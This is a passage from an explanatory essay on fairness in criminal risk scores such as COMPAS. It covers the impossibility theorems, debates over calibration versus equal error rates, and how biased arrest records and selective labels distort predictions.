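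Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect, with every reoffender scoring 1 and everybody else scoring 0, or if the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, giving everyone the shared base rate as their score would meet all three conditions, but the score would be useless for telling people apart. A more informative score could still violate the conditions.

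The idea of the proof is short. Calibration fixes the average score of a group. If 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, 20% of those with a score of 0.2, and so on, then the scores in the group add up to the number of reoffenders, and the average score equals the base rate p. Let x be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. The group's average is a mixture of the two:

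(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x, the average score of people who do not reoffend, and y, the average score of those who do, to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, so the equation can hold for both groups only when 1 − y is zero. This requires perfect prediction, with every reoffender scoring 1 and everyone else 0. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 30% and a calibrated score averages 0.6 for reoffenders in both groups, it must average 0.40 for the others in the first group and 0.17 for those in the second.

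Smola and Smola (2026) point out in *The Pokémon Theorem* that researchers on educational and employment tests had found conflicts of this kind by the 1970s. They add the criterion that the score should have the same distribution in both groups, so that the tool flags both at the same rate. When base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one can satisfy any two of equal flagging, equal error rates and calibration. Equal flagging rules out calibration because the average of a calibrated score is the base rate, which differs between the groups. Equal flagging also conflicts with equal error rates. A tool that catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, and wrongly flags the same share of the others, will flag a larger share of the group with more reoffenders, unless it flags reoffenders no more often than anyone else.

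### Why a different model shows the same gap

If the gap came from a flaw in Northpointe's formula, a different model trained on the same data might avoid it. Farič and Bratko (2025) tested this in *Machine bias: new experiments with COMPAS data*, using the 6,150 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file. They trained simple models on 80% of the defendants, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this ten times. The models were right 66% to 67% of the time. Farič and Bratko compared these results with figures from earlier studies, including one in which lay people read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend.

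| | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people not told the defendant's race | 37% | 27% | 29% | 40% |
| COMPAS, as Farič and Bratko report it | 40% | 25% | 31% | 48% |
| Logistic regression on six items, without race | 29% | 15% | 37% | 62% |
| The same regression with race added | 31% | 15% | 35% | 61% |
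| Decision tree on age band and prior offences | 35% | 20% | 31% | 51% |

The COMPAS row differs somewhat from ProPublica's false positive rates of 45% and 23%. The regressions flagged fewer people than COMPAS, which lowers the false positive rates and raises the false negative rates for both groups. In every row, Black defendants have the higher false positive rate and white defendants the higher false negative rate. Leaving race out of the regression made almost no difference. The gap in false positive rates was smallest for the lay people, at 10 percentage points.

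A model that predicts reoffending with any accuracy will give high scores more often to the group with the higher rate of recorded reoffending. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), Sam Corbett-Davies and others have argued that this happened with COMPAS, partly because Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, which predict reoffending. A single threshold then flags a larger share of the group with the higher rate, including a larger share of its members who will not reoffend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At every shared threshold, the group with the higher base rate had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

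Farič and Bratko suggest that the pattern reflects disparities in arrests and sentencing, as well as wider economic inequality, but they did not test this. All their models learned from the same arrest records, so the models' agreement is not evidence that the records are accurate.

Other data give the same result. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, trained four models on records from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice. The verdict depended on the definition of fairness:

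- Among people who did not reoffend, all four models wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people, by 4 to 9 points. By this measure they were biased against Black people.
- Among people whom the models expected not to reoffend, white people were more likely to bear the prediction out, by 1 to 5 points. Joshi counts this as bias against white people, because they had to look safer to get the same favourable prediction.
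- Three of the models failed a test of calibration. The fourth and most accurate, with 73.7% of predictions right, passed it.

The models' accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 73.7%, and even the more accurate ones did not meet all the fairness criteria at once. The details call for some caution because Joshi gives the number of records as 250,000, while the counts in the paper's tables add up to 25,750. The significance tests also count gaps of a single percentage point as violations, so nearly every model fails nearly every test.

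### How close can a tool come?

The proofs concern exact equality, which few officials would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values of two groups to differ by a few percentage points each. They found that a margin of five points often made it possible to meet all three criteria when the base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differed by 20.

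They tested this on five datasets covering school exams in Ukraine, student grades in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census records. For each combination of outcome and group, a program looked for a set of people to flag that kept all three gaps within the margin without lowering the positive predictive value. It found one in 29 of the 32 combinations. Such sets were easier to find when base rates were near 50%. The program found one for an outcome on which racial groups differed by 21 points, with rates between 49% and 69%, but none for a German exam on which rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points, with rates of 27% and 9%.

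This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the program already had the outcomes when it chose whom to flag. Bell and colleagues showed that suitable selections exist, but acknowledge that finding a model that makes them is a separate problem. They also used no data on reoffending.

The identity does allow such a tool in Broward County, where the base rates in ProPublica's file differ by 12 points. Suppose a tool had a positive predictive value of 59% for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants, and false negative rates of 50% and 55%. The false positive rates would then be 23% and 27%, so no gap would exceed five points. However, the tool would be right about only 59% of Black defendants, while COMPAS was right about 64%. Other combinations might reduce accuracy less, but the example shows how a tool can reach near-equality by predicting less accurately for one group.

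None of this contradicts the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This approximate version does not specify how close to equal or perfect these must be when the margin is five points, and calculations by Bell and colleagues suggest that such a margin allows a moderate difference in base rates.

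Another way round the theorem is to apply different criteria to different outputs. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, pointed out that the proofs concern a single output that must be calibrated and also have equal error rates across groups. COMPAS produces both a score and a label of higher or lower risk, so they required the score to be calibrated and the label to have equal error rates. Using the Broward data and a threshold of 0.54, they adjusted the scores until both conditions held.

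A simplified version shows how this is possible. Return to the imagined tool with the white group's error rates for everyone. It could give each person the reoffending rate of their own group and label:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score if flagged | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Score if not flagged | 0.40 | 0.29 |

These scores are calibrated, and flagging people in both groups at the same threshold of 0.54 gives equal error rates. The balance conditions still fail, since Black defendants who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.47 and white defendants who do not reoffend have an average of 0.36. The flags also have unequal predictive values, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. Their actual method keeps more of the detail in the original scores, but it has to move some people to a different score at random.

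If a developer gives up predictive parity, the difference in base rates forces very little inequality in the other measures. Smola and Smola prove a lower limit on the sum of the gap in flagging rates between the groups and the larger of the two gaps in error rates. The limit is the difference in base rates multiplied by how much more often the tool flags reoffenders than other people. In Broward County the base rates differed by 12 points, and COMPAS flagged white reoffenders 29 points more often than other white defendants, so a tool that informative needs gaps totalling only about 3.5 points. COMPAS's gaps totalled about 45 points, 24 in flagging rates and 21 in false positive rates. Most of its racial gap was therefore avoidable unless the tool also had to keep its positive predictive values about equal.

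### Where the base rates come from

Both proofs take the base rates as given. Kleinberg and colleagues say they assume no particular process behind the outcomes, and the algebra is the same whether a difference in recorded reoffending comes from behaviour, policing or record-keeping errors. A difference in base rates therefore does not necessarily mean that the groups behave differently.

Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of her analysis. She cites FBI clearance rates of 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the recorded base rates can differ even when the true ones are the same. For example, 60% of both groups in Broward County might have reoffended, with police arresting 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. That would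 produce the recorded rates of 51% and 39% in ProPublica's file. The identity would still hold for the arrests, but the measured false positive rates would be calculated as if the reoffenders whom police missed had not reoffended. If COMPAS flagged those reoffenders as often as it flagged the arrested ones in the same group, its false positive rate among people who truly did not reoffend would have been about 39% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants. The measured gap of 21 points would then understate a true gap of about 30.

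Equalising the recorded rates does not guarantee fairness either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The standard measures then indicated parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked against data from audit studies, which test employers directly.

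Base rates may also respond to the decisions made with a tool. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people whose behaviour depends partly on what happens if a tool flags them. In their model, an institution first equalises the error rates by randomly changing some classifications, then adjusts the penalties until both groups offend at the same rate. Because the base rates are then equal, the error rates and the predictive values can both match across the groups. The result is theoretical and depends on people responding to the penalties as the model assumes. It may also require the institution to punish one group more severely for the same flag.

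## Which fairness criterion should count?

The proofs show that no realistic tool can meet every fairness criterion when base rates differ, but not that every criterion matters. If equal error rates, for instance, had nothing to do with fairness, officials could use a calibrated score and ignore the conflict. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have therefore argued about which criteria a fair tool must meet.

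### The case for calibration

Officials use a score to decide what to believe about a person, so a score that means different things for different groups misleads them. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a scale on which 80% of white defendants with a score of 8 reoffend, but only 60% of Black defendants do. A court that detains everyone who scores 8 or more will needlessly detain 40% of the Black defendants with a score of 8 and 20% of the white ones. This has the same effect as using an accurate scale and openly detaining Black defendants at 6 and white defendants at 8.

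*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) argues that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven proposed criteria that fairness might require. In its invented case, organisers give each person a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. They then send people at random to room A or room B and try to predict whose coin will land heads. The method with the best expected results uses the label as the score, predicts heads if it is above 0.5, and ignores the rooms.

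Suppose that 12 people in room A have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
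| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Calibration holds, since 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the other scores match their outcomes in the same way. Every row in the table differs between the rooms, and so do the other two criteria on Hedden's list, which are ratios of these quantities. Yet nobody has been wronged for being in room B. The method makes more mistakes there only because the coins are closer to fifty-fifty. Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of the ten criteria that fail.

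Hedden accepts that the rooms differ from races. People were in the rooms by chance, whereas race affects where people live, how they behave and what ends up on their records. Hedden replies that a single fair case that breaks a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not always require it. This is correct, but a critic can still say that fairness requires the criterion only where group membership shapes people's lives. Similarly, a reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that Hedden's argument does not apply to most systems now in use, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them.

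A more recent objection to calibration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* attributes to Hu (2025), is that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will not be calibrated for every other grouping unless it is perfectly accurate. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County but not by sex, since women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Another philosopher, Eva, holds that only socially significant groups are likely to interest us. That is a sensible way to choose which groups to test, but if the social meaning of a group decides which comparisons count, an example about meaningless rooms carries less weight.

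### How the spread of risk affects error rates

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the statistical case against using error rates as a fairness criterion. They argue that a group's error rates depend heavily on its risk distribution, meaning how many of its members are at each level of risk.

| Risk of reoffending | People from Northtown | People from Southtown |
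|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 20 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 15 | 30 |
| 80% | 5 | 30 |

The court detains everyone with a risk of 50% or more. If people would reoffend at exactly these rates after release, the results are:

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 35% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 7 of 65 = 11% | 18 of 46 = 39% |
| False negative rate | 22 of 35 = 63% | 12 of 54 = 22% |
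| Positive predictive value | 13 of 20 = 65% | 42 of 60 = 70% |

Every score is right and everyone faces the same rule, but Southtown's false positive rate is more than three times Northtown's. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. On this view, the court treats the two towns equally if the marginal case, the least risky person it detains, is equally risky in both. Error rates also count everyone far from the margin, so they mostly reflect how risk is distributed in each town.

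To make the false positive rates match, the court would have to raise the threshold for Southtown. Detaining only its 30 people with a risk of 80% would cut its false positive rate to 6 of 46, or 13%. But 30 people from Southtown would then go home while 15 people from Northtown with the same 60% risk stayed in jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated that, for violent reoffending in Broward County, equal false positive rates would require replacing a shared threshold of 25% with thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Their text gives the 17% to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, because they explain that white defendants would face the stricter rule.

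False positive rates can also fall without anybody being better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors starting to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people. The new defendants are low-risk, so courts release them. If 1,000 more Black people had been charged in this way and none had reoffended, the false positive rate for Black defendants in the Broward data would have dropped from 45% (805 of 1,795) to 29% (805 of 2,795).

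Long reaches the same conclusion with an example about marking essays. A teacher has two sections of 30 students. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. However, 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 wrongly get a B, compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2.

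Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper but got a B. He complains that being in his section made this mistake four times as likely. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long argues that if a gap in error rates gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that the gap is unfair.

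The weak point is the assumption that Filbert's paper had the same chance of a B in either section. If the teacher's mistakes depended only on whether a paper deserved an A or a B, the error rates would be about the same in both sections. They were 10% and 40%, so either section 2's A papers were closer to the borderline, or the section affected the marking. Filbert has a complaint only in the second case, and the rates are not enough to tell which explanation is right. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) also gives reason to doubt that Long's premise holds everywhere. It establishes conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, which economists generally define as nobody preferring someone else's position to their own.

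A Black defendant with the same answers and record as a white defendant would get the same COMPAS score, but the same conduct may not have given them the same record. Long accepts that biased policing probably makes COMPAS miscalibrated as a measure of reoffending, even if it predicts rearrest equally well for both groups. Long sees this as a reason to correct the scores, but thinks equalising false positive rates is the wrong way to do it.

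There is a little evidence on what people consider fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer detectors used on two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated joint systems that were 88% accurate for both groups, 83% accurate for both, or 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants favoured equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no figures for those models. When the separate models differed, participants tended to think it fairer to keep the difference.

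This is weak support for Corbett-Davies and Goel. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university engineering department, graduate residences and LinkedIn groups for data scientists, and they asked about diagnosis, where a false alarm does not put anyone in jail. Their abstract also contradicts their introduction on whether unbalanced training data made participants more or less willing to accept a gap.

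### What calibration can hide

A lender can also easily discriminate with a calibrated score. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Suppose it lends to anyone with a default risk below 20%, and that in one postcode half of the applicants have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%. If the bank used a score based on income and credit history, the safer half could borrow. If it used a score based only on the postcode, everyone would get 30% and the bank would reject them all. The postcode score would still be calibrated, because 30% of the Black applicants and 30% of the white applicants with that score would default. If most Black applicants live in such postcodes, the bank could use this score to reject most of them. This closely resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

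They propose using all the information that improves the estimate and then applying one threshold to everybody. By that standard, calibration alone does not show that COMPAS is fair, because the tool may still have ignored useful information. There is little sign of this in the Broward file, where Farič and Bratko's simple models were barely more accurate than COMPAS, but the file holds only a few facts about each person.

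Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, raises a different objection, that calibration concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. In one example, a mother finds a bat in the house with her baby. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but recommends the injections because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, although her belief is the same in both. The right action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which the accuracy of a score does not determine.

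Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of wrongful flags to missed reoffenders. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's ratio was about 1.5 for Black defendants and about 0.8 for white defendants. This looks as if someone had decided that wrongly flagging a Black defendant mattered half as much as wrongly flagging a white defendant.

The invented towns show why this may not be so. The court applied one rule to everyone, but made 18 wrongful detentions and 12 wrongful releases in Southtown, against 7 and 22 in Northtown. Hellman accepts that the ratio between the two errors depends on base rates, and treats a gap only as a reason to suspect that the records may be biased or that the tool may be adding to an earlier injustice. Babic and Johnson King (2025), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly see unequal ratios as initial evidence that someone does not care equally about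 both groups. In Broward County this evidence is limited, because the difference in recorded reoffending would produce much of the gap anyway. The suspicion is then that the records themselves are biased.

The costs of mistakes can justify treating groups differently, even for critics of equal error rates. In the simplest version of Corbett-Davies and Goel's model, detaining someone has a cost c and preventing a crime has a benefit b. Detention is worthwhile if the person's risk, r, multiplied by b is greater than c, which gives the threshold:

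r = c/b

If preventing a crime does four times as much good as detaining someone does harm, the risk threshold for detention is 25%. If detention did 50% more harm to Black defendants, their threshold would be 37.5%. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. Long adds that each extra wrongful detention may do more damage in a community where many harmless people are already in jail, which would also justify a higher threshold there. So Long and ProPublica could both support detaining fewer Black defendants. But Long's adjustment would depend on how much harm detention does to each group, and would disappear if the harm were equal, while an adjustment that equalised false positive rates would depend on the groups' distributions of risk, regardless of which group was worse off.

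Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of traits such as race. The right fairness criterion then depends on what justifies detention. If a person's estimated risk justifies it, people with equal risk should face the same threshold. If only the crime they would actually have committed can justify it, everyone who would not have reoffended should have the same chance of detention, which means equal false positive rates. Long accepts this second idea where officials know the facts. If 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip and 30 must stay behind, each should have the same 20% chance of missing out. Long thinks the idea does not apply to courts, because they do not know who will reoffend.

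### Comparing people one at a time

Several proposals compare individuals instead of group averages. Dwork and colleagues (2012) suggested that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Almost everyone can agree with this, because it does not specify what makes two people similar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, treating like cases alike supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute, since people can be alike in their scores or in what they go on to do. Corbett-Davies and Goel's single threshold offers one way to define similarity, as similar risk.

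Kusner and colleagues proposed a more definite criterion, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* defines a prediction as fair in this sense only if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Any input that depends on group membership makes the prediction unfair. Testing Brisha Borden's score of 8 would mean asking what she would have scored had she been white, allowing for any differences that would have made to her home, her schooling and her dealings with the police. COMPAS would very probably fail this test because it relies on arrest history, as would nearly any other tool that uses criminal records.

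That may be too strict to be useful, and it may also be unclear what the comparison means. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that race and sex are partly made up of the facts that such comparisons try to hold fixed or change. They give the example of an algorithm that favours mathematics graduates when predicting who will be a good programmer. If being a man in our society partly consists of being steered towards mathematics, the algorithm is using sex even without a column for it. If being Black in America partly consists of being more closely policed, one cannot change a defendant's race and leave the policing as it was. Weinberger (2022) replies that researchers can still study the effects of signals of race. This works well for a judge who sees the defendant, but less well for COMPAS, which receives no direct signal of race.

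### Judging the policy as well as the score

Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the problem is more basic than the choice of criterion. As Hellman summarises the article, past and present racial inequalities in crime and arrests mean that any method of predicting crime from existing information will produce racial inequality. This applies to a judge's hunches as much as to COMPAS. Better records would remove errors in the data, but scores based on perfectly accurate records would still be higher for the people an unequal society had treated worst.

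Hellman argues elsewhere that officials have a moral reason not to carry an injustice forward into new decisions, although other reasons can outweigh it. Grant (2023) points out that disadvantaged people often have few of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would never reoffend has trouble proving it. A statistical adjustment that changes how many poor people a court detains still cannot give this person better evidence.

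Green and Hu (2018) object to treating a conflict between statistics as proof that fairness is impossible, which they call "mistaking the map for the territory". A court can change whom it detains, for how long and on what conditions, and a table of error rates shows none of these choices. Hedden makes a related point about charging people to drive into a city at rush hour. The charge takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes, but the city could keep it and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, officials could leave an accurate score unchanged and set different thresholds for different groups, or pay for reforms outside the courts.

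Hedden admits that such remedies may be politically impossible, and that a company selling scores often has no power over them. Changing the algorithm may then be the best option left. A developer in that position would find it hard to act on the advice to judge the whole policy.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, also want people to choose policies by their consequences. In their example, a college wants a class that is both diverse and well prepared. They prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that are worse on both counts than another the college could have chosen. One prominent criterion even forces the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. They note that legislators still propose such criteria. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not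 pass, would have required pretrial tools to have equal error rates across groups.

Anyone who judges an algorithm by its consequences must still decide whose interests count. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of the decision-maker, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. In the redlining example, Corbett-Davies and Goel count the bank's conduct as discrimination because it sacrifices profit by turning away good customers. If rejecting them had been profitable, the bank would have passed that test. Kasy wants researchers to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, between groups and within them. For risk scores, that means finding out what happened to defendants after courts adopted a tool.

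### When a high score brings help

Long asks what would change if officials used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Suppose Broward County had offered a voluntary job programme to everyone with a score of 5 or more. The defendants COMPAS wrongly flagged would have received help they did not need, which would waste money but hardly harm them. The people harmed would be the reoffenders COMPAS missed, who would get no help. COMPAS missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, so white defendants would have the stronger complaint.

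Equalising the false positive rates would make matters worse for Black defendants, because the county would have to raise their threshold and refuse some of them a place while offering one to white defendants with the same risk. Mayson and Grant also argue that extra false positives for Black people seem unfair if the result is jail, but not if it is a useful service. The ratio c/b also changes. If a job programme always worked and cost a tenth of the benefit of preventing a crime, it would be worth offering to anyone with a risk above 10%. Calibration matters in both settings, because officials need to know what a score of 7 means.

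Some real uses of COMPAS are hard to classify as punishment or help. California, for example, places high-risk parolees with specialised agents. An agent with more time for each parolee might help one find a job, or might notice a breach of parole that a busier agent would have missed. Whether a false positive harms the parolee depends on what the agent does.

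## How do past records carry bias into a prediction, and can it grow?

A score can pass the tests used in the Broward County dispute and still be wrong about who offends, because those tests used arrests to measure offending. Bias can also come from the facts used to calculate a score, and from the lack of outcome data on people whom a court kept in jail.

### When an arrest stands in for an offence

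Imagine two districts, Riverside and Hillside, each with 4,000 people on probation. In both districts, half of these people have an 80% chance of offending in any two-year period and the other half have a 20% chance, so 2,000 people offend in each district in each period. Riverside has more patrols, so police there arrest half of the people who offend, compared with a quarter in Hillside.

A developer builds a score from two facts: whether police arrested the person in the last two years, and where the person lives. The score is the share of similar people whom police arrest in the next two years.

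| | People | Offend in the next two years | Arrested in the next two years (the score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, earlier arrest | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 340 (34%) |
| Riverside, no earlier arrest | 3,000 | 1,320 (44%) | 660 (22%) |
| Hillside, earlier arrest | 500 | 340 (68%) | 85 (17%) |
| Hillside, no earlier arrest | 3,500 | 1,660 (47%) | 415 (12%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated for arrest in both districts, but it predicts offending very badly. Someone from Riverside with a clean record scores 22%, while someone from Hillside with an earlier arrest scores 17% despite being far more likely to offend. If officials set the threshold at 20%, they would flag everybody in Riverside and nobody in Hillside.

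An arrest is a proxy label here, a recorded event that stands in for the behaviour itself. Label bias occurs when the proxy misrecords the behaviour at different rates for different groups. It can also affect records of failure to appear, which pretrial tools predict because courts may detain people who are likely to flee. But *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) points out that these records count any missed court date, and that people miss court because of work, transport and scheduling problems, which are more common among poorer defendants.

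### How closely arrests track offending

Drug arrest records are biased against Black people, as most critics of COMPAS expect. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by law professor Ignacio Cofone and information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai, cites an estimate that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States but only 12.5% of illegal drug users. On those figures, a Black user is nearly three times as likely to be arrested as other users. The comparison is rough, because police also arrest people for selling drugs and a count of users ignores how often each person uses them. Corbett-Davies and Goel also regard minor crimes such as drug offences as the more troublesome label, and note that many tools still count them.

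Many researchers have trusted arrests for violence more than other arrests, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using crimes that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated how often police made an arrest.

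| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

A model trained on these arrests would instead understate the risk of violence from Black offenders relative to white offenders.

Most of the gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one. Detroit had the same effect on the figures for Michigan. Fogliato and colleagues suggest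 that police may put less effort into solving assaults and robberies of Black victims, and that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

These records cover only crimes that police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The estimated effect of an offender's race also changed size, and sometimes direction, depending on which incidents the regression included, so it is unwise to correct a score with one national figure for racial bias in arrests. A tool that covers all of Tennessee would probably understate the risk of people from Memphis, and a tool that covers all violent crime would understate the risk of sex offenders, because police rarely make an arrest for rape.

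### Inputs that carry group information

If the developer in the invented example deletes the district and uses only the earlier arrest, the score becomes 28% for people with an arrest and 17% for people without one, wherever they live. A threshold of 20% now flags only people with an earlier arrest, and in both districts 68% of them go on to offend. Deleting the district makes the score a better guide to offending, even though the score then uses less information.

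Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, worked out when adding information makes a risk score worse. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is still more likely to be arrested in future. Adding the neighbourhood to the score therefore improves its prediction of arrest but worsens its prediction of offending.

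The better score fails the standard test of calibration within groups. Among people who score 28%, police later arrest 34% in Riverside and 17% in Hillside. An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the score was too lenient on Riverside and might recommend putting the district back into the score.

Removing the district leaves some of the bias, because an earlier arrest also depends on the number of patrols. Officials would still flag 1,000 people in Riverside and 500 in Hillside. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, who was a public defender in New Orleans before she wrote *Bias In, Bias Out*. She recalled that three past arrests meant little for a Black man there, because police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", but seemed a very bad sign for a white man.

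Other inputs carry group information less obviously. COMPAS asks whether there is much crime in the person's neighbourhood, and people's ideas about crime and race can affect the answer. Some tools use the arresting officer's charge, before any prosecutor has reviewed it. Income and employment can predict arrest partly because poorer people live in places with more patrols. Developers must also decide whether to count convictions for conduct that is now legal, and how long a missed court date should stay on someone's record. Bao and colleagues cite research in which recent circumstances predicted reoffending as well as criminal history did, so developers may be freer to drop old records than their usual reliance on them suggests.

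### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A court can find out whether a defendant would have reoffended only if it releases them. This is the selective labels problem. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 whose families came to court to support them and detains the other 40. Police later rearrest 12 of the 60, so a model trained on these records would put the risk of rearrest for such defendants at 20%. If 18 of the 40 would also have been rearrested, the true risk across all 100 is 30%. A court that relied on the model and released everyone like them would see 30 rearrests per 100 defendants instead of the 20 it expected.

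Race complicates this if judges do not apply the same standard to everyone. If they release Black defendants only when they see strong signs of low risk that are not recorded in the file, those released will be unusually low-risk, and the model will understate the risk for Black defendants in general. If judges detain Black defendants for reasons unrelated to risk, those released may be typical of Black defendants, but the file would look the same in both cases.

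A sample can also be wrong because it comes from a different place, as when a state other than Michigan uses Northpointe's pretrial scale, which is based on a Michigan sample. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that even local data can mislead after a policy change, since the people a court releases under the new rules may differ from those it released before.

These faults also affect the many fairness papers that rely on ProPublica's file. Researchers typically treat the recorded arrests as the truth, run a new algorithm and report that the gap between Black and white defendants has shrunk. Bao and colleagues argue that the file cannot support such claims. The follow-up periods are uneven, as Barenstein found, and the two-year window includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, which have no bearing on whether pretrial release was safe. The file also lists Hispanic as a race and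 has no category for Pacific Islanders. Bao and colleagues cite another study in which officers recorded the race of the same people inconsistently, except for people they had recorded as Black.

They go on to ask whether any criminal justice dataset could serve as an ethical benchmark. That doubt seems too sweeping to me given the evidence about the COMPAS file, which is good enough to show how COMPAS scores related to arrests in one county. However, a new method's success on the file is very little evidence that a court using it would treat people more fairly.

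### Can a model make the bias worse?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that models like COMPAS enlarge the racial bias in their data, and that correcting a model for fairness need not make it less accurate at predicting crime.

Their evidence comes from three methods, each of which compares Black people in ProPublica's files with other people who are alike in every other recorded respect:

- FACE (Fair on Average Causal Effect) reweights the groups. If the Black people are younger on average, each young Black person counts for less and each young person of another race counts for more, until the ages match.
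- FACT (the same, "on the Treated") matches Black people with similar people of other races and discards anyone without a good match.
- A causal forest repeatedly splits the data into small sets of similar people, measures the racial gap in scores within each set and averages the results.

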